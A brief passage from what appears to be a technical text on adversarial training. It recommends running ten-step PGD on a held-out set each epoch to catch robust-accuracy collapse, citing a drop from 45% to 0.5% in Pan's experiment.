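Running AutoAttack repeatedly during training would usually take too much compute, but ten-step PGD is practical to run on a held-out set after each epoch. It would have caught the collapse in Pan's experiment, where accuracy fell from 45% to 0.5% between one epoch and the next.
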